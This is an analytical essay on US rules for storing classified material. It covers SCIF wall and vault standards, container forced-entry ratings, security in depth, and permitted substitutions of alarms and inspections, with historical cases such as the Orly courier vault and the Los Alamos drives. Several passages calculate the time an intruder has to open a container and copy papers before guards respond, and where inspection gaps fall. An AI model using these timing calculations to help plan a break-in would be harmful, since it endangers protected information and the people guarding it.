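A vault is far stronger, with walls, floor and ceiling of at least eight inches of concrete, reinforced with ⅝-inch steel rods in a six-inch grid. If a building can't support the concrete, quarter-inch steel plate may replace it. Agencies may also buy a GSA-approved modular vault. The specification requires every vault to have a Class 5 door, which is rated for how long it resists forced entry, but the concrete has no such rating.

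Cofer and Rau say a Class 6 door is acceptable inside the United States, but the specification contains no such exception. Class 6 containers have no forced-entry rating, so a project team that relied on their briefing could build a room of eight-inch concrete with a door that isn't rated to resist force.

The briefing also brings together the minimum wall for each kind of SCIF:

| Use of the SCIF | United States | Abroad, lower-risk sites | Abroad, highest-risk sites |
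|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage without security in depth | Wall B or C | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Open storage with security in depth | Wall A | Wall B or C | Vault |
| Closed storage | Wall A | Wall B or C | Wall B or C |
| Continuous operation | Wall A | Wall A | Wall B or C |
| Secure working area | Wall A | Wall A | Not allowed |

Every SCIF abroad must have security in depth. If the SCIF uses open storage, cleared Americans should also be present around the clock, either in the building or in the SCIF itself.

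The chapter on foreign sites requires walls to provide "five minutes of forced-entry protection" and refers builders to Walls B and C. The requirement doesn't specify the tools or the number of attackers, so it is much vaguer than a container's rating in man-minutes. A crew with a powered saw would presumably need less time than one person with a crowbar.

### Why closed storage needs less of a wall

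The specification sets no forced-entry or acoustic requirement for a closed-storage area where nobody discusses classified matters. The area needs no acoustic protection because there is no speech to overhear. It presumably needs no forced-entry protection because an intruder who breaks through the wall must still open locked steel cabinets while guards respond to the alarm.

In open storage, papers are left out in the room, so an intruder who gets through the wall can start photographing them at once. If the room also lacks security in depth, meaning an outer layer where someone might notice the intruder earlier, the wall is the only obstacle. The specification therefore requires extra protection for such rooms against both forced and surreptitious entry.

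The same reasoning applies to SCIFs with an inner area for material that only some of the staff may see. If the whole SCIF is approved for open storage, a private office with an access-controlled door is enough for open storage of that material. If the SCIF is approved only for closed storage, the inner area's own perimeter must meet the open-storage standard.

This reasoning has a gap, because the closed-storage rule requires a GSA-approved container but not a Class 5 one. A SCIF may therefore have Class 6 cabinets behind a plasterboard wall, and neither is rated to resist force for any length of time. The site then depends on the alarm and the guards, and on forced entry leaving damage that staff will find later.

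That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a theft nobody notices. But it is hard to reconcile with the Intelligence Community's standard, which requires every SCIF perimeter to be a physical barrier to forced, covert and surreptitious entry. An intruder has to break plasterboard to get through it, but it offers little resistance to force.

### What counts as security in depth

If officials find that a domestic open-storage SCIF has security in depth, its walls don't have to be reinforced with metal or plywood, and guards are allowed more time to respond.

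The Intelligence Community's standard defines security in depth as the accrediting official's acceptance of factors that "enhance the probability of detection" before an intruder gets into the SCIF. At least one recognised layer must be present. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists four:

- a military base, an embassy compound, another government compound, or a contractor's compound with a dedicated response force of US persons;
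- a controlled building with its own access controls, such as alarms and restrictions on lifts and stairwells;
- controlled offices next to or around the SCIF, with an alarm;
- a fenced compound with an access-controlled gate for vehicles or pedestrians.

The first item is unclear about whether a government compound also needs the dedicated response force. For the controlled building and the offices, the organisation that owns the SCIF must either manage the controls itself or have a formal agreement covering them. The office alarm only has to follow the manufacturer's instructions, a lower standard than for the SCIF's own alarm. The official may also accept other measures that make detection more likely.

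A different definition of security in depth applies to contractors' ordinary open storage areas. It is a determination that the contractor's "layered and complementary" controls are sufficient to deter and detect unauthorised entry and movement within the facility. Its examples include fences, visitor controls, video monitoring and random guard patrols outside working hours. DCSA interprets "layered and complementary" as two or more layers.

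So a contractor needs two layers for an ordinary Secret workshop, while one can be enough for a SCIF. A single layer can be anything from a fence to an entire military base, and the SCIF has stricter rules on walls, doors and alarms, which makes the difference less odd. But the number of layers is a poor measure of how well they work.

### Who decides

DCSA decides whether a contractor's open storage area has acceptable security in depth. If it doesn't, DCSA won't approve the room unless people on site can meet the shorter response time. The contractor describes the layers of security on a form that stays with the room, and a later change to the area may require new approval.

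The head of each intelligence agency or department element has the power to accredit SCIFs and may delegate it to one named accrediting official. That official may delegate decisions about particular SCIFs. A site security manager recommends the wall type, and the accrediting official approves it.

Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive, only someone other than the accrediting official may grant a waiver of the standards. A finding of security in depth isn't a waiver, so the accrediting official can approve Wall A for an open-storage SCIF without a second official's signature. Exceeding the standard does require a waiver, for example to put Wall B around a closed-storage SCIF in the United States.

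This makes the approval process easier for the weaker wall than for the stronger one. There is a reasonable motive for controlling extra requirements, since agencies are supposed to share SCIFs and one cautious agency could otherwise raise everyone's costs. It is less clear why the decision to let a site do without the stronger wall needs no independent review.

### A yes-or-no finding

An outer layer counts as security in depth if it makes detection more likely, but the definition sets no minimum increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that patrols and sensors on a military base would detect 80 percent of intruders before they reached one SCIF, and that a fence with a locked gate would detect 10 percent before they reached another. An accrediting official could approve the same plasterboard wall for both SCIFs, even though 20 out of 100 intruders would reach the first undetected and 90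 would reach the second.

Requiring more layers doesn't necessarily solve this. If two layers detect an intruder with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two layers that each detect 30 percent of intruders would together detect 51 percent if they worked independently, which is worse than a single layer that detects 60 percent. In practice the layers are often not independent, so together they would detect even fewer. One stolen badge might open the gate, the building and the lift, and an employee who already has a badge passes all three without raising suspicion.

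The fence is the weakest item on the official list. The specification requires a controlled gate but no sensor on the fence, so an intruder can climb it without setting off an alarm. A guard or passer-by might notice, and that possibility is enough to satisfy the definition. But the fence mostly adds delay before detection, and the Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026) warns that delay at that stage does little to help guards intercept an intruder.

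That guide, which is advisory, shows what a graded approach could look like. Its own definition of security in depth includes the ability to delay intruders and respond with force. Planners first choose the tools they expect attackers to carry, from a few quiet hand tools to explosives. They then give each layer the delay time of its weakest part and add up the times.

For example, a building's outer shell might take five minutes to breach, an inner partition one minute and the secure room another five. If sensors detect the intruder at the outer shell, the delay after detection is 11 minutes. If they detect the intruder only at the room, it is five minutes. A yes-or-no finding doesn't record this difference.

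This method also has limits. According to the guide, nobody can completely predict a forced entry, because attackers can combine tools, numbers and time in too many ways. The guide's times also measure resistance to force, while security in depth is mainly about detection. A covert intruder who unlocks each door might spend very little time at each.

### Judgment and its costs

The best reason to leave the decision to an official is that nobody has the data for a better rule. Estimating how often a fence or a lobby guard detects a foreign intelligence officer would require a record of many attempts, including the successful ones that nobody noticed. Without it, a required probability such as 70 percent would be a guess, however precise it looked. An official can at least consider who rents the floor above and any classified reports on the local threat.

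A fixed list could also waste a lot of money. In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler argue that the intelligence directive was meant to give officials latitude, but agencies have turned it into a compliance exercise. Spangler was chief information security officer of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and Adler is a retired Air Force investigator. They say the unnecessary work may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but they show no calculation and cite no particular SCIF.

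Spangler and Adler also claim that compliance is as likely to leave some facilities underprotected as to overprotect others. A checklist sets the same requirements for a quiet suburban office and a tower shared with a foreign tenant, unless an official is willing to distinguish them. If they are right, the problem is that officials exercise too little judgment.

An official's judgment about security in depth is hard to check because the standard requires only that detection become more likely. Two competent officials could disagree about the same lobby without either being wrong under the definition. The accrediting official must document the finding in the site's construction plan and facility checklist, but the completed checklist may be classified or otherwise restricted, so outsiders can't compare decisions across sites.

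A lenient finding also affects other agencies, which may use a SCIF that has no waiver. The general federal rule requires them to accept an existing approval at the same level without demanding upgrades. An agency that would have insisted on Wall B may therefore keep its material behind Wall A because another agency's official accepted a fence as security in depth.

Findings can also go out of date. A neighbouring tenant may move out and take its alarm system, or a landlord may stop paying for night guards. The requirement for a formal agreement reduces this risk, but someone still has to notice when an agreement lapses. Under the general rule, security reviews normally happen no more than once a year unless the facility or its ownership changes.

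Officials could keep their discretion and still make the finding easier to check. For each layer, they could record what would detect an intruder on a night when no one is there, who would receive the warning, and whether a stolen badge would defeat that layer along with the others. They wouldn't need to estimate a probability. The record would distinguish a patrolled base from an unwatched fence, and the next agency to use the room could dispute specific points in it.

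## Which protections may replace which

Federal rules let an agency replace some protections with others, such as using an alarm instead of having an employee make rounds. Section 2001.43(b) of the federal regulations (eCFR) lists the permitted substitutions. Most entries include a time limit, which readers can compare with the container ratings to see how nearly equal the alternatives are.

### The permitted combinations

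| Material | Where the agency keeps it | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | GSA-approved container or vault | One of: inspection every two hours; an alarm with a 15-minute response; or security in depth, if the lock meets FF-L-2740 |
| Top Secret | Open storage with security in depth | An alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Top Secret | Open storage without security in depth | An alarm with a five-minute response |
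| Secret | GSA-approved container or vault | Nothing |
| Secret | Open storage | Security in depth, plus either inspection every four hours or an alarm with a 30-minute response |
| Confidential | Any of the above | No supplemental control |

The regulation lists no additional controls for Top Secret vaults. The table includes them because ISOO applied the container options to vaults in Notice 2012-03 and kept that rule in its August 2026 notice.

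NAVFAC lists both Class 5 and Class 6 containers as acceptable for all three levels of classification. An office that chooses Class 6 therefore doesn't have to arrange a faster response to make up for the container's lack of a forced-entry rating.

The provisions on Secret open storage are hard to reconcile. One sentence lets an agency store Secret material in the same manner as Top Secret, which would include a room without security in depth and with a five-minute response. Another requires security in depth for all Secret open storage. On a strict reading, a room could be good enough for Top Secret but not for Secret. The *Industrial Security Letter* (2012) from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, avoided this result by accepting a five-minute response for Secret rooms without sufficient security in depth. But the letter also listed security in depth among the conditions for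 approving any open storage, so it had much the same contradiction.

The contractor rule on eCFR adopts the whole table, except that the overseeing agency may allow a 30-minute response for Top Secret. This exception doesn't distinguish containers from open storage, so on its face it could raise the limit from five minutes to 30 for a room with papers on the desks and no security in depth.

The rules for SCIFs allow fewer substitutions. A closed-storage SCIF in the United States needs approved containers and an alarm with a 15-minute response, and its managers can't substitute inspection rounds for the alarm. For open storage, the response must come within five minutes, or within 15 if the site has security in depth, as in the general rule. Abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires security in depth for every SCIF but still sets a five-minute response for open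 storage. Officials may depart from the foreign standards at lower-risk sites if security in depth is effective.

### The combinations against the clock

This table compares the rated minimum times, halved for two people who share the work evenly, with the two Top Secret controls that have a time limit:

| Kind of entry | One person | Two people | Alarm with 15-minute response | Inspection every two hours |
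|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | 20 hours | 10 hours | Responders arrive many hours before the container is open | The work takes up at least ten gaps between checks, or five with two people |
| Covert | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Responders arrive halfway through one person's work, or just as two people finish | The entry fits between checks |
| Forced, Class 5 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | The container is open 5 or 10 minutes before responders arrive | The entry fits, but the next check should find the damage |
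| Forced, Class 6 | No rated time | No rated time | The rating promises no delay | The entry may fit, but the next check should find the damage |

The alarm column assumes that the alarm reaches the monitoring station just as work on the container begins. A motion sensor should react earlier, when the intruder enters the room, which gives responders slightly more time. A 30-second alarm delay on the main door gives them less, and would be enough to let two people open the container covertly before a 15-minute response arrives.

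The intruders still have to find the papers, copy them and leave. Let W be the container's rating in man-minutes, k the number of people sharing the work, and X the time they need for everything else after the alarm. R is the response time, and S is the time responders need to reach the room after they arrive. The responders catch the intruders there if:

W ÷ k + X > R + S

If R is 15 minutes and S is five, an intruder who forces a Class 5 container alone has ten minutes left to copy the contents and get out. Two intruders have 15 minutes, and someone who opens a Class 6 container quickly could have nearly 20. At an assumed five seconds a page, an intruder could photograph 120 pages in ten minutes.

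If the contractor exception raises R to 30 minutes, the person forcing the Class 5 container has 25 minutes instead of ten, and a lone intruder could open a container covertly just as the guards reach the site. The equation also assumes that the guards go into the room, but uncleared contractor guards don't always have to.

All these figures use the rated minimums, and the forced-entry rating covers only hand tools.

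The regulation treats inspections and alarms as alternatives, but an intruder may have eight times as long between inspections as before someone responds to an alarm. For Top Secret containers, the limits are 120 minutes between inspections and 15 minutes for an alarm response. For Secret open storage, they are 240 and 30 minutes. The figures may have been chosen as a set, though the regulation doesn't explain them.

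The difference is smaller on average, because an intruder who starts at a random moment has, on average, only half the interval left before the next check. Even so, an alarm is much better against covert entry. If a container takes a lone intruder 30 minutes to open, responders who arrive after 15 minutes and go in promptly will interrupt the attempt. Checks every two hours have a one-in-four chance of interrupting it, or one in eight if two people can open the container in 15 minutes.

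Security in depth can replace both the alarm and the inspection rounds for a Top Secret container with an FF-L-2740 lock. Few containers fail the lock condition, because manufacturers have fitted these locks to new containers since 1992. No response time applies. If the outer layers miss a lone intruder on Friday night, the rule doesn't require anyone to check the container until the office reopens on Monday, which gives the intruder more than the 20 hours the container is rated to resist surreptitious entry.

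This option can be the strongest of the three or the weakest, because a finding of security in depth requires no minimum chance of detection.

**Security in depth for ten minutes.** In Top Secret open storage, security in depth doesn't replace the alarm. It gives the responders ten more minutes. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how long an intruder needs in the room. Let p be the chance that the outer layers detect an intruder early enough for guards to stop them. If the room alarm always works and responders act as soon as they arrive, the outcomes are:

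| Time the intruder needs after the room alarm | Five-minute response, no security in depth | 15-minute response, security in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 minutes | Escapes | Guards stop the intruder with probability p |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Guards stop the intruder | Guards stop the intruder with probability p |
| More than 15 minutes | Guards stop the intruder | Guards stop the intruder |

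The exchange helps against fast intruders and hurts against those who need between five and 15 minutes. If a fraction f of intruders need less than five minutes and a fraction m need five to 15, the gain is f × p and the loss is m × (1 − p). The exchange stops at least as many intruders overall only if:

p ≥ m ÷ (f + m)

If fast and slower intruders are equally common, the outer layers must stop at least half of all intruders to make up for the slower response. If slower intruders are twice as common as fast ones, the outer layers must stop two-thirds. Those at a patrolled military base might do that, but a fence with a locked gate probably wouldn't.

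A practical reason to permit the exchange anyway is that a five-minute response usually requires guards on or very near the site, which many offices can't afford. Visible patrols may also deter intruders, an effect the calculation leaves out.

### What the rules appear to protect against

Several of these combinations would be hard to explain if the main aim were to catch a thief at the container. Top Secret papers may be stored in a Class 6 container that someone could force open before the guards arrive. Secret papers in the same type of container need no alarm, rounds or guards.

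The combinations make more sense if the rules are mainly meant to make *undetected* access difficult. Surreptitious entry takes far longer than any of the permitted response or inspection times. Forced entry can be quick, but it leaves damage that shows the owner that the secret has been compromised. This is an inference from the numbers, since the regulation doesn't explain how its drafters chose them.

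The official wording partly supports this view. Agencies must store classified information under conditions "designed to deter and detect unauthorized access", but the regulation contains no guarantee that those conditions will prevent it. Anyone who learns of a possible loss or compromise must report it immediately, and the agency must then investigate and assess the damage.

The rules for sending classified documents are stronger evidence. Secret papers may travel within the United States by registered mail, inside two wrappings that must each provide reasonable evidence of any tampering. The recipient must have a way to check for tampering on arrival. An envelope does almost nothing to stop a thief, but it can show that somebody opened it. Top Secret papers may not go by post and normally need a courier or a direct handover, so tamper evidence alone isn't enough for the most sensitive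 material.

Older official explanations put more weight on stopping the intruder. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Chapter V Safekeeping and Storage*, which appears to date from the 1980s, required storage conditions "adequate to prevent unauthorized persons from gaining access". Planners were to make entry so difficult that an intruder would hesitate, or to provide for the intruder's capture. The chapter also described physical security as defence in depth or "accumulated delay time", which suggests that barriers were meant to delay intruders until guards arrived. But it stated that absolute security was unattainable.

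The Department of Defense's *Information Security Program Regulation* (1995), a proposed rule, divided an alarm system's work into detection, communication, assessment and response. It called them equally important and said none could be left out. A system meant only to reveal a break-in afterwards wouldn't need a fast response.

The current rules for SCIFs abroad also contain figures that would fit a race between an intruder and the response force. Many of these SCIFs need walls with five minutes of forced-entry protection. Adding the ten man-minutes of a Class 5 container gives 15 minutes for a lone intruder, exactly the response time for closed storage. But the match may be a coincidence, and the sum works only if the alarm goes off when the attack on the wall begins. If a motion sensor inside the room detects the intruder first, the five minutes at the wall have already passed. The rules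 also accept Class 6 containers, which add no forced-entry time and would bring the total down to five minutes.

Officials do seem to care about catching intruders, because response times of five and 15 minutes would be an expensive way merely to learn that somebody had been there. A quick response can stop some intruders, and it can let guards check whether an alarm was real before an intruder has removed the evidence and left. But the rules don't guarantee that guards will arrive before a competent thief has finished.

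### Limits on exchange

The SCIF specification lets an accrediting official accept a "mitigation", a non-standard way of meeting a requirement, such as a different type of wall, additional security measures or a new procedure. The official must be able to verify the mitigation and must document that it gives at least as much protection as the standard.

Equipment chosen for its test results is an exception. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that untested equipment can't make up for the absence of such equipment, for example the FF-L-2740 combination lock. This is reasonable because nobody can tell by looking at a lock whether it would resist radiography for 20 man-hours, whereas an engineer can judge much of a wall's strength from its materials and thickness. The ban applies to untested equipment, so it leaves unclear whether an official could accept, in place of the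 lock, a guard who never leaves the door.

A SCIF that doesn't meet the standard, even with mitigations, needs a waiver. Once a room has a waiver, other agencies no longer have to accept it as it is, and may require further measures to reduce the risk before they use it. Officials therefore have an incentive to describe a departure from the standard as an equivalent mitigation rather than seek a waiver.

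The general federal rule is more permissive. Under section 2001.40(b), an agency head, or someone the agency head designates, may adopt "alternative measures" when operational needs require them. The decision must take account of:

- how sensitive, valuable and crucial the information is;
- known and expected threats;
- vulnerabilities;
- the benefits of each countermeasure compared with its cost.

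The alternative must be enough to "reasonably deter and detect" loss or unauthorised disclosure. This is less strict than the SCIF specification, which requires equal protection. An agency could adopt measures it knew to be weaker than the standard, as long as it judged them reasonable.

This power also covers containers. ISOO confirmed in its 2026 notice that agencies have not been allowed to use containers without GSA approval since October 2012 unless authorised under section 2001.40(b), so an agency head could approve a cabinet that no GSA laboratory has tested. For Secret and Confidential material, an agency head may also approve key-operated locks in special circumstances, if the agency has procedures to control and account for the keys.

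An agency that uses alternative measures must document them and send a description to ISOO's director, but the regulation doesn't require ISOO to approve them. Agencies that share the information or the facility may ask for a copy. The agency doesn't have to send ISOO anything for "temporary, unique situations", and the regulation sets no limit on how long these may last.

This power doesn't cover information from foreign governments, so an agency can't store it less securely merely because the agency's own operations require it. NATO information has separate instructions, and a treaty or other agreement may set different terms for other foreign material.

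Contractors face more paperwork. DCSA approves every open storage area for Top Secret material, but it lets some contractors approve their own areas for Secret and Confidential material. A contractor that does so has to certify that the area meets the construction rules. DCSA also requires the file to include the security-in-depth plan with its approval letter, the alarm certificate, a floor plan and any exceptions to the contractor rule. These documents at least let a later inspector see which protections the contractor substituted for others.

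### Earlier schemes, including one with points

The armed services have tried other ways of balancing containers against guards and alarms. The Navy once used a points system, described in *Communication Security*, a chapter from a 1960s training manual for Navy radio operators. The user scored the storage arrangements from a table, added up the points and checked the total against a graph showing how many points different types and quantities of documents needed at each level of classification.

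These are some of the values:

| Protection | Points |
|---|---|
| Masonry building or commissioned ship | 15 |
| Wooden container, any lock | 2 |
| Metal container with a key lock | 5 |
| Metal container with a combination lock | 15 |
| Lightweight steel safe | 20 |
| Heavy steel safe | 30 |
| Bank vault | 40 |
| Guard checks the container every hour | 20 |
| Guard checks the container every 30 minutes | 25 |
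| Guard stays at the container | 35 |
| Supporting guard force | 20 |
| Alarm that detects entry to the general area | 25 |
| Alarm that detects approach to the container, tampering or opening | 30 |
| Access control in effect | 5 |
| Access control necessary but missing | −20 |

The manual's example is a heavy steel safe in a ship's code room. The ship scored 15 points, the safe 30, the code clerk on watch 35 and the access controls 5, for a total of 85. That was enough to store everything except the most sensitive class of Secret material and the two most sensitive classes of Top Secret.

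Under the old table, a heavy safe counted as much as an alarm that detected someone approaching the container, and an alarm on the general area counted as much as a guard's check every 30 minutes. Today's rule lets an agency with a Top Secret container choose between an alarm and a check every two hours, so an inspection interval four times as long now counts as an alternative to an alarm. The comparison is rough, because alarms and containers have changed since the 1960s and the old table didn't specify how quickly anyone had to respond.

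Adding points could also produce strange results. Suppose papers are in a wooden box in a masonry building, with a guard beside the box, a supporting guard force, an area alarm and access controls. The total is 15 + 2 + 35 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 102, which is 17 more than the total for the ship with the steel safe. The guards might make the box the safer of the two, but if the guard beside it fell asleep or took a bribe, the box itself would give the papers almost no protection. The present rule avoids this by requiring an approved container, vault or room before an agency may choose among the additional controls.

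The points also look more precise than the evidence behind them. The manual doesn't explain why a heavy safe is worth 30 points rather than 25, or why it gets the same score whether the nearest guard is two minutes or an hour away. Adding the points treats each protection as independent, but the delay a safe provides is much more useful when an alarm has already alerted the guards.

The Army's later rule used conditions instead of points. It allowed sites to keep Top Secret material in an alarmed area without a container if the arrangement protected the material at least as well as a container or vault would. Local officials had to consult an Army technical office on whether it did. Guards had to be able to respond within five minutes, or within 15 if at least two people whose main duty was controlling access occupied the area continuously. A site that could meet neither of these response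 conditions couldn't use the area for Top Secret material.

The response times are the same as in today's rule for Top Secret open storage, but the condition for allowing the longer one has changed. The Army required two people on duty, whereas an agency now needs a finding of security in depth. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. The staffing needed may help explain the change, although the current regulation doesn't give a reason. An inspector can more easily verify that two people are on duty than that a building's outer layers are good enough.

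The Army also allowed weaker containers in more secure surroundings. A filing cabinet secured by a steel bar and padlock was normally suitable only for Confidential papers, because the padlock could be forced open. The Army allowed Secret papers in such a cabinet if it was inside a vault or an alarmed area. Federal rules ended this practice in October 2012 by prohibiting the storage of Secret material in containers without GSA approval.

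In the United States, the Army used to require an alarm or guards for Top Secret containers only if the area was outside government control or didn't meet the Army's building standards. Abroad, every site had to have continuous guards, inspections every two hours or an alarm with a 15-minute response. The current rule keeps the inspection and alarm options and applies them in the United States too. It also allows security in depth instead, so an office on a military base in the United States may still not need an alarm.

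The Defense Department's 1995 proposal kept the same general approach, with a 15-minute response for Top Secret. For Secret material in obsolete cabinets that had no GSA approval and relied on an alarm, it allowed 45 minutes, more than four times the current forced-entry rating of a Class 5 container. That limit seems unlikely to have been based on the time a burglar would need.

The proposal also ranked old locks from 1 to 4 by how urgently they needed replacing. Locks on ordinary Top Secret containers in the United States had priority 1, meaning immediate replacement, if the surroundings were uncontrolled, and priority 4 if the department controlled the area, for example with guards, identity checks or restricted lifts. Controlled surroundings could therefore compensate for an old lock until it failed. Locks on vault doors protecting Top Secret material had priority 1 in either case. The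 rankings only set the order of replacement, so a site couldn't add them up or use them to offset other weaknesses.

The department set measurable standards for automated entry systems. A card reader had to have less than a 5 percent chance of admitting an unauthorised person after three attempts. The limit fell to 1 percent if the system also required a personal code, and to 0.5 percent if it added a biometric check such as a fingerprint. The guards and identity checks that could move an old lock from priority 1 to priority 4 had no comparable limit.

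## What the record of the system proves

People who call the classified storage system "proven" may mean that the equipment passed its tests, that outsiders have rarely broken in, or that the secrets stayed secret. GSA's tests are well documented. The public record shows almost no break-ins, but that is hard to interpret. Some of the United States' most important secrets did not stay secret, mostly because people with authorised access took them.

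### Tests of equipment and tests of buildings

A GSA listing is good evidence that testers failed to open samples of a new container within the rated times. Security at a working site also depends on whether employees lock the container and arm the alarm, and on how quickly guards arrive. Laboratory tests don't measure how well all of these work together.

The Defense Department expects sites to periodically test the physical security of buildings with computers on its network, according to a checklist item reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Physical Penetration Testing* (2026). A site that never runs such a test gets only a low-severity finding. The results don't appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell how often the test teams get in.

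Compliance inspections are weak evidence that the system works. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which reviewed security across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, reported that fewer than 1 percent of routine inspections of defence contractors ended in an unsatisfactory rating. That could mean that contractors were very careful or that the inspections were easy to pass, and the amount of effort spent on inspections doesn't settle which. Inspectors spent 480 hours at one contractor's five facilities in 1992 and 1,423 hours at the same five in 1993, although the contractor had 68 percent fewer documents by then.

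### Break-ins by outsiders

The commission found "no documented evidence" that a foreign power's agent had ever broken into a classified area inside the United States. It attributed the great majority of past compromises to cleared people who could get around the barriers. It also cited a classified study which found that, over 40 years, initial and routine searches for hidden microphones at domestic sites had turned up few devices, and that the overwhelming majority of technical attacks on American interests had happened abroad.

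This is the best evidence that outsiders rarely break in, because the commission could draw on material that the public can't see. But it stops in 1994, covers only the United States and counts only documented cases. In December 1999 the FBI detained a Russian intelligence officer, Stanislav Gusev, while he was recording transmissions from a bug in a State Department conference room. A foreign service had managed to get equipment into a government headquarters, though it was in a conference room rather than a safe, and whoever planted it may have had permission to be there.

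Czechoslovak intelligence had tried something similar in the 1960s, according to *Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a chapter of an official history. Its officers wanted to plant a listening device in the base of a bookcase in the office of the State Department's director for Eastern Europe. They turned to a department messenger, Frank Mrkva, instead of breaking in. They met him 48 times over more than four years and paid him $3,440. But Mrkva had gone to the FBI as soon as they offered him money, and he gave the device to its agents. The plan failed because he reported it, not because a lock or an alarm stopped it. The building's security may have helped indirectly, by forcing the officers to rely on an insider.

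How much an empty record proves depends on the kind of entry. Suppose intruders have succeeded *n* times, and each success has a chance *d* of ever coming to light. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody knows of any is:

P = (1 − d)ⁿ

For a forced entry, *d* might be 95 percent, so a single success would stay unknown only 5 percent of the time. For a surreptitious entry, *d* might be 5 percent, so twenty successes would all stay unknown about 36 percent of the time. These percentages are invented, but forced entries really are easier to detect. The clean record is therefore good evidence that foreign agents haven't been forcing open cabinets in American offices, but weak evidence about agents who can open a safe and close it again.

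A British case shows how ordinary locked storage can fail against someone who is close to secret papers but has no right to read them. Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, describes Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara, who photographed thousands of documents for Germany in 1943 and 1944. The embassy kept its less secret papers in a guarded building but the most secret ones in locked boxes at the ambassador's residence. Bazna copied a key that the ambassador had left unattended while bathing. Camp concludes that proper storage would have made the spying impossible. That may be a little too strong, since a valet would also have had plenty of time to look for a safe combination, but proper storage would have made the spying much harder.

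### The courier vault at Orly

The best-documented theft from an American vault took place in the early 1960s at the Armed Forces Courier Center at Orly airfield, near Paris. The center kept sealed pouches bound for American commands in Europe overnight in a triple-locked vault. Sergeant Robert Lee Johnson, a Soviet agent since 1953, worked there. When he was on duty alone, he took pouches out and handed them to Soviet officers, who copied the contents and resealed the pouches. He then returned them to the vault.

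*The man who handed hundreds of American secrets to the KGB*, a newspaper column by Jushkin told largely from the Soviet side, gives more detail. It is unofficial but agrees with the American account on the main points. In Jushkin's version, the concrete building had one massive door, and an American soldier always stood outside on working days. KGB officers in Paris judged that they had almost no chance of getting in covertly, so they looked for an agent who could work there. On days off, no guard stood outside, and one staff member stayed inside around the clock. Johnson's colleagues disliked this duty and paid him to take their turns.

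Two combination locks and a key lock protected the envelopes. Jushkin writes that Johnson learned one of the combinations with a portable X-ray device, the only one the KGB had made. The first theft was on the night of 15 December 1962. Johnson delivered the envelopes by about 11 p.m. and had them back by 3:30 a.m. He was on duty twice a month until the end of April 1963, which gave him nine or ten nights. The Soviet team could process up to 30 envelopes a night, so he could have passed them at most 300.

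The building kept outsiders out, but the practice of leaving one person alone with the vault all night failed. The clearance process also failed to detect that Johnson had applied for his Top Secret clearance at the KGB's request, and the seals didn't show that somebody had opened the pouches.

An alarm with a timed response would have made little difference, because guards would have had no reason to respond to the presence of the man on duty. Inspection rounds wouldn't have helped much either, since Johnson's own clearance would have qualified him to make them. A modern lock, which resists radiography for 20 man-hours, would have helped more, but someone who spent whole nights alone with it twice a month could accumulate those hours quickly.

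The storage system did not expose Johnson. According to Thompson's *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)*, the case against him was based on confessions by his wife and his accomplice and on information from a KGB defector. The government learned only then that somebody had opened the pouches, about two years after the last theft in Jushkin's chronology. A Defense Department spokesperson said that if war had come before the discovery, the damage "might very well have been fatal".

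### The missing drives at Los Alamos

In 2000 the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico lost track of two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which deals with improvised or stolen nuclear devices. They held data that could help a hostile country develop a nuclear weapon. On 7 May team members went to secure the drives because of a wildfire in the region and found them missing from the vault. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the weapons design division's security perimeter.

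Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, both former members of Congress, reviewed the incident for the Secretary of Energy. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they could not establish whether someone had lost, misplaced or stolen the drives, or whether the drives had been behind the copier all along. They estimated that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. The laboratory's director, John Browne, told senators that the drives had probably disappeared about six weeks before anyone noticed, according to GCN's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). He also acknowledged that one of the 26 team members with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them without anyone knowing.

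At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Upton said these 26 people could remove the drives at any time without creating a written record. The vault may therefore have worked as intended, since it kept out people without access and the 26 had no need to defeat it. The failure was in tracking the drives, and it was discovered only because of a wildfire. Container ratings and response times would matter here only if an outsider had got in unnoticed, and Baker and Hamilton report no evidence of that.

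Finding the drives didn't rule out that someone had copied them, because a copied drive looks the same as an uncopied one. The same amount of material on paper would have taken a long time to photograph and been hard to carry. Baker and Hamilton argued that gathering so much material on one small device had changed the risk, even if "Secret" was the right classification for each document. They wanted such collections encrypted and classified by their combined sensitivity. The general federal rule doesn't take quantity into account, so a vault with a library of Secret papers needs no more protection than one with a single Secret page, though nuclear weapons data also falls under the Energy Department's own rules.

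Staff also reported the loss late. They had eight hours to tell senior managers that classified material was missing, but Browne didn't hear until 1 June, 25 days after the discovery. Some employees argued that the drives weren't truly missing until 30 May, when the team had confirmed that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Management rejected this argument. Browne testified that the laboratory faxed its notice to the Energy Department at 5:07 p.m. on the day he found out (Browne 2000, *Testimony of John C. Browne*).

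Los Alamos then expanded its logs of vault entries and exits, shortened its access lists, started putting bar codes on items and changed every vault combination, according to *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (Orr, 2000). The logs and bar codes address what went wrong, but new combinations only keep out people who know the old ones and should no longer have access.

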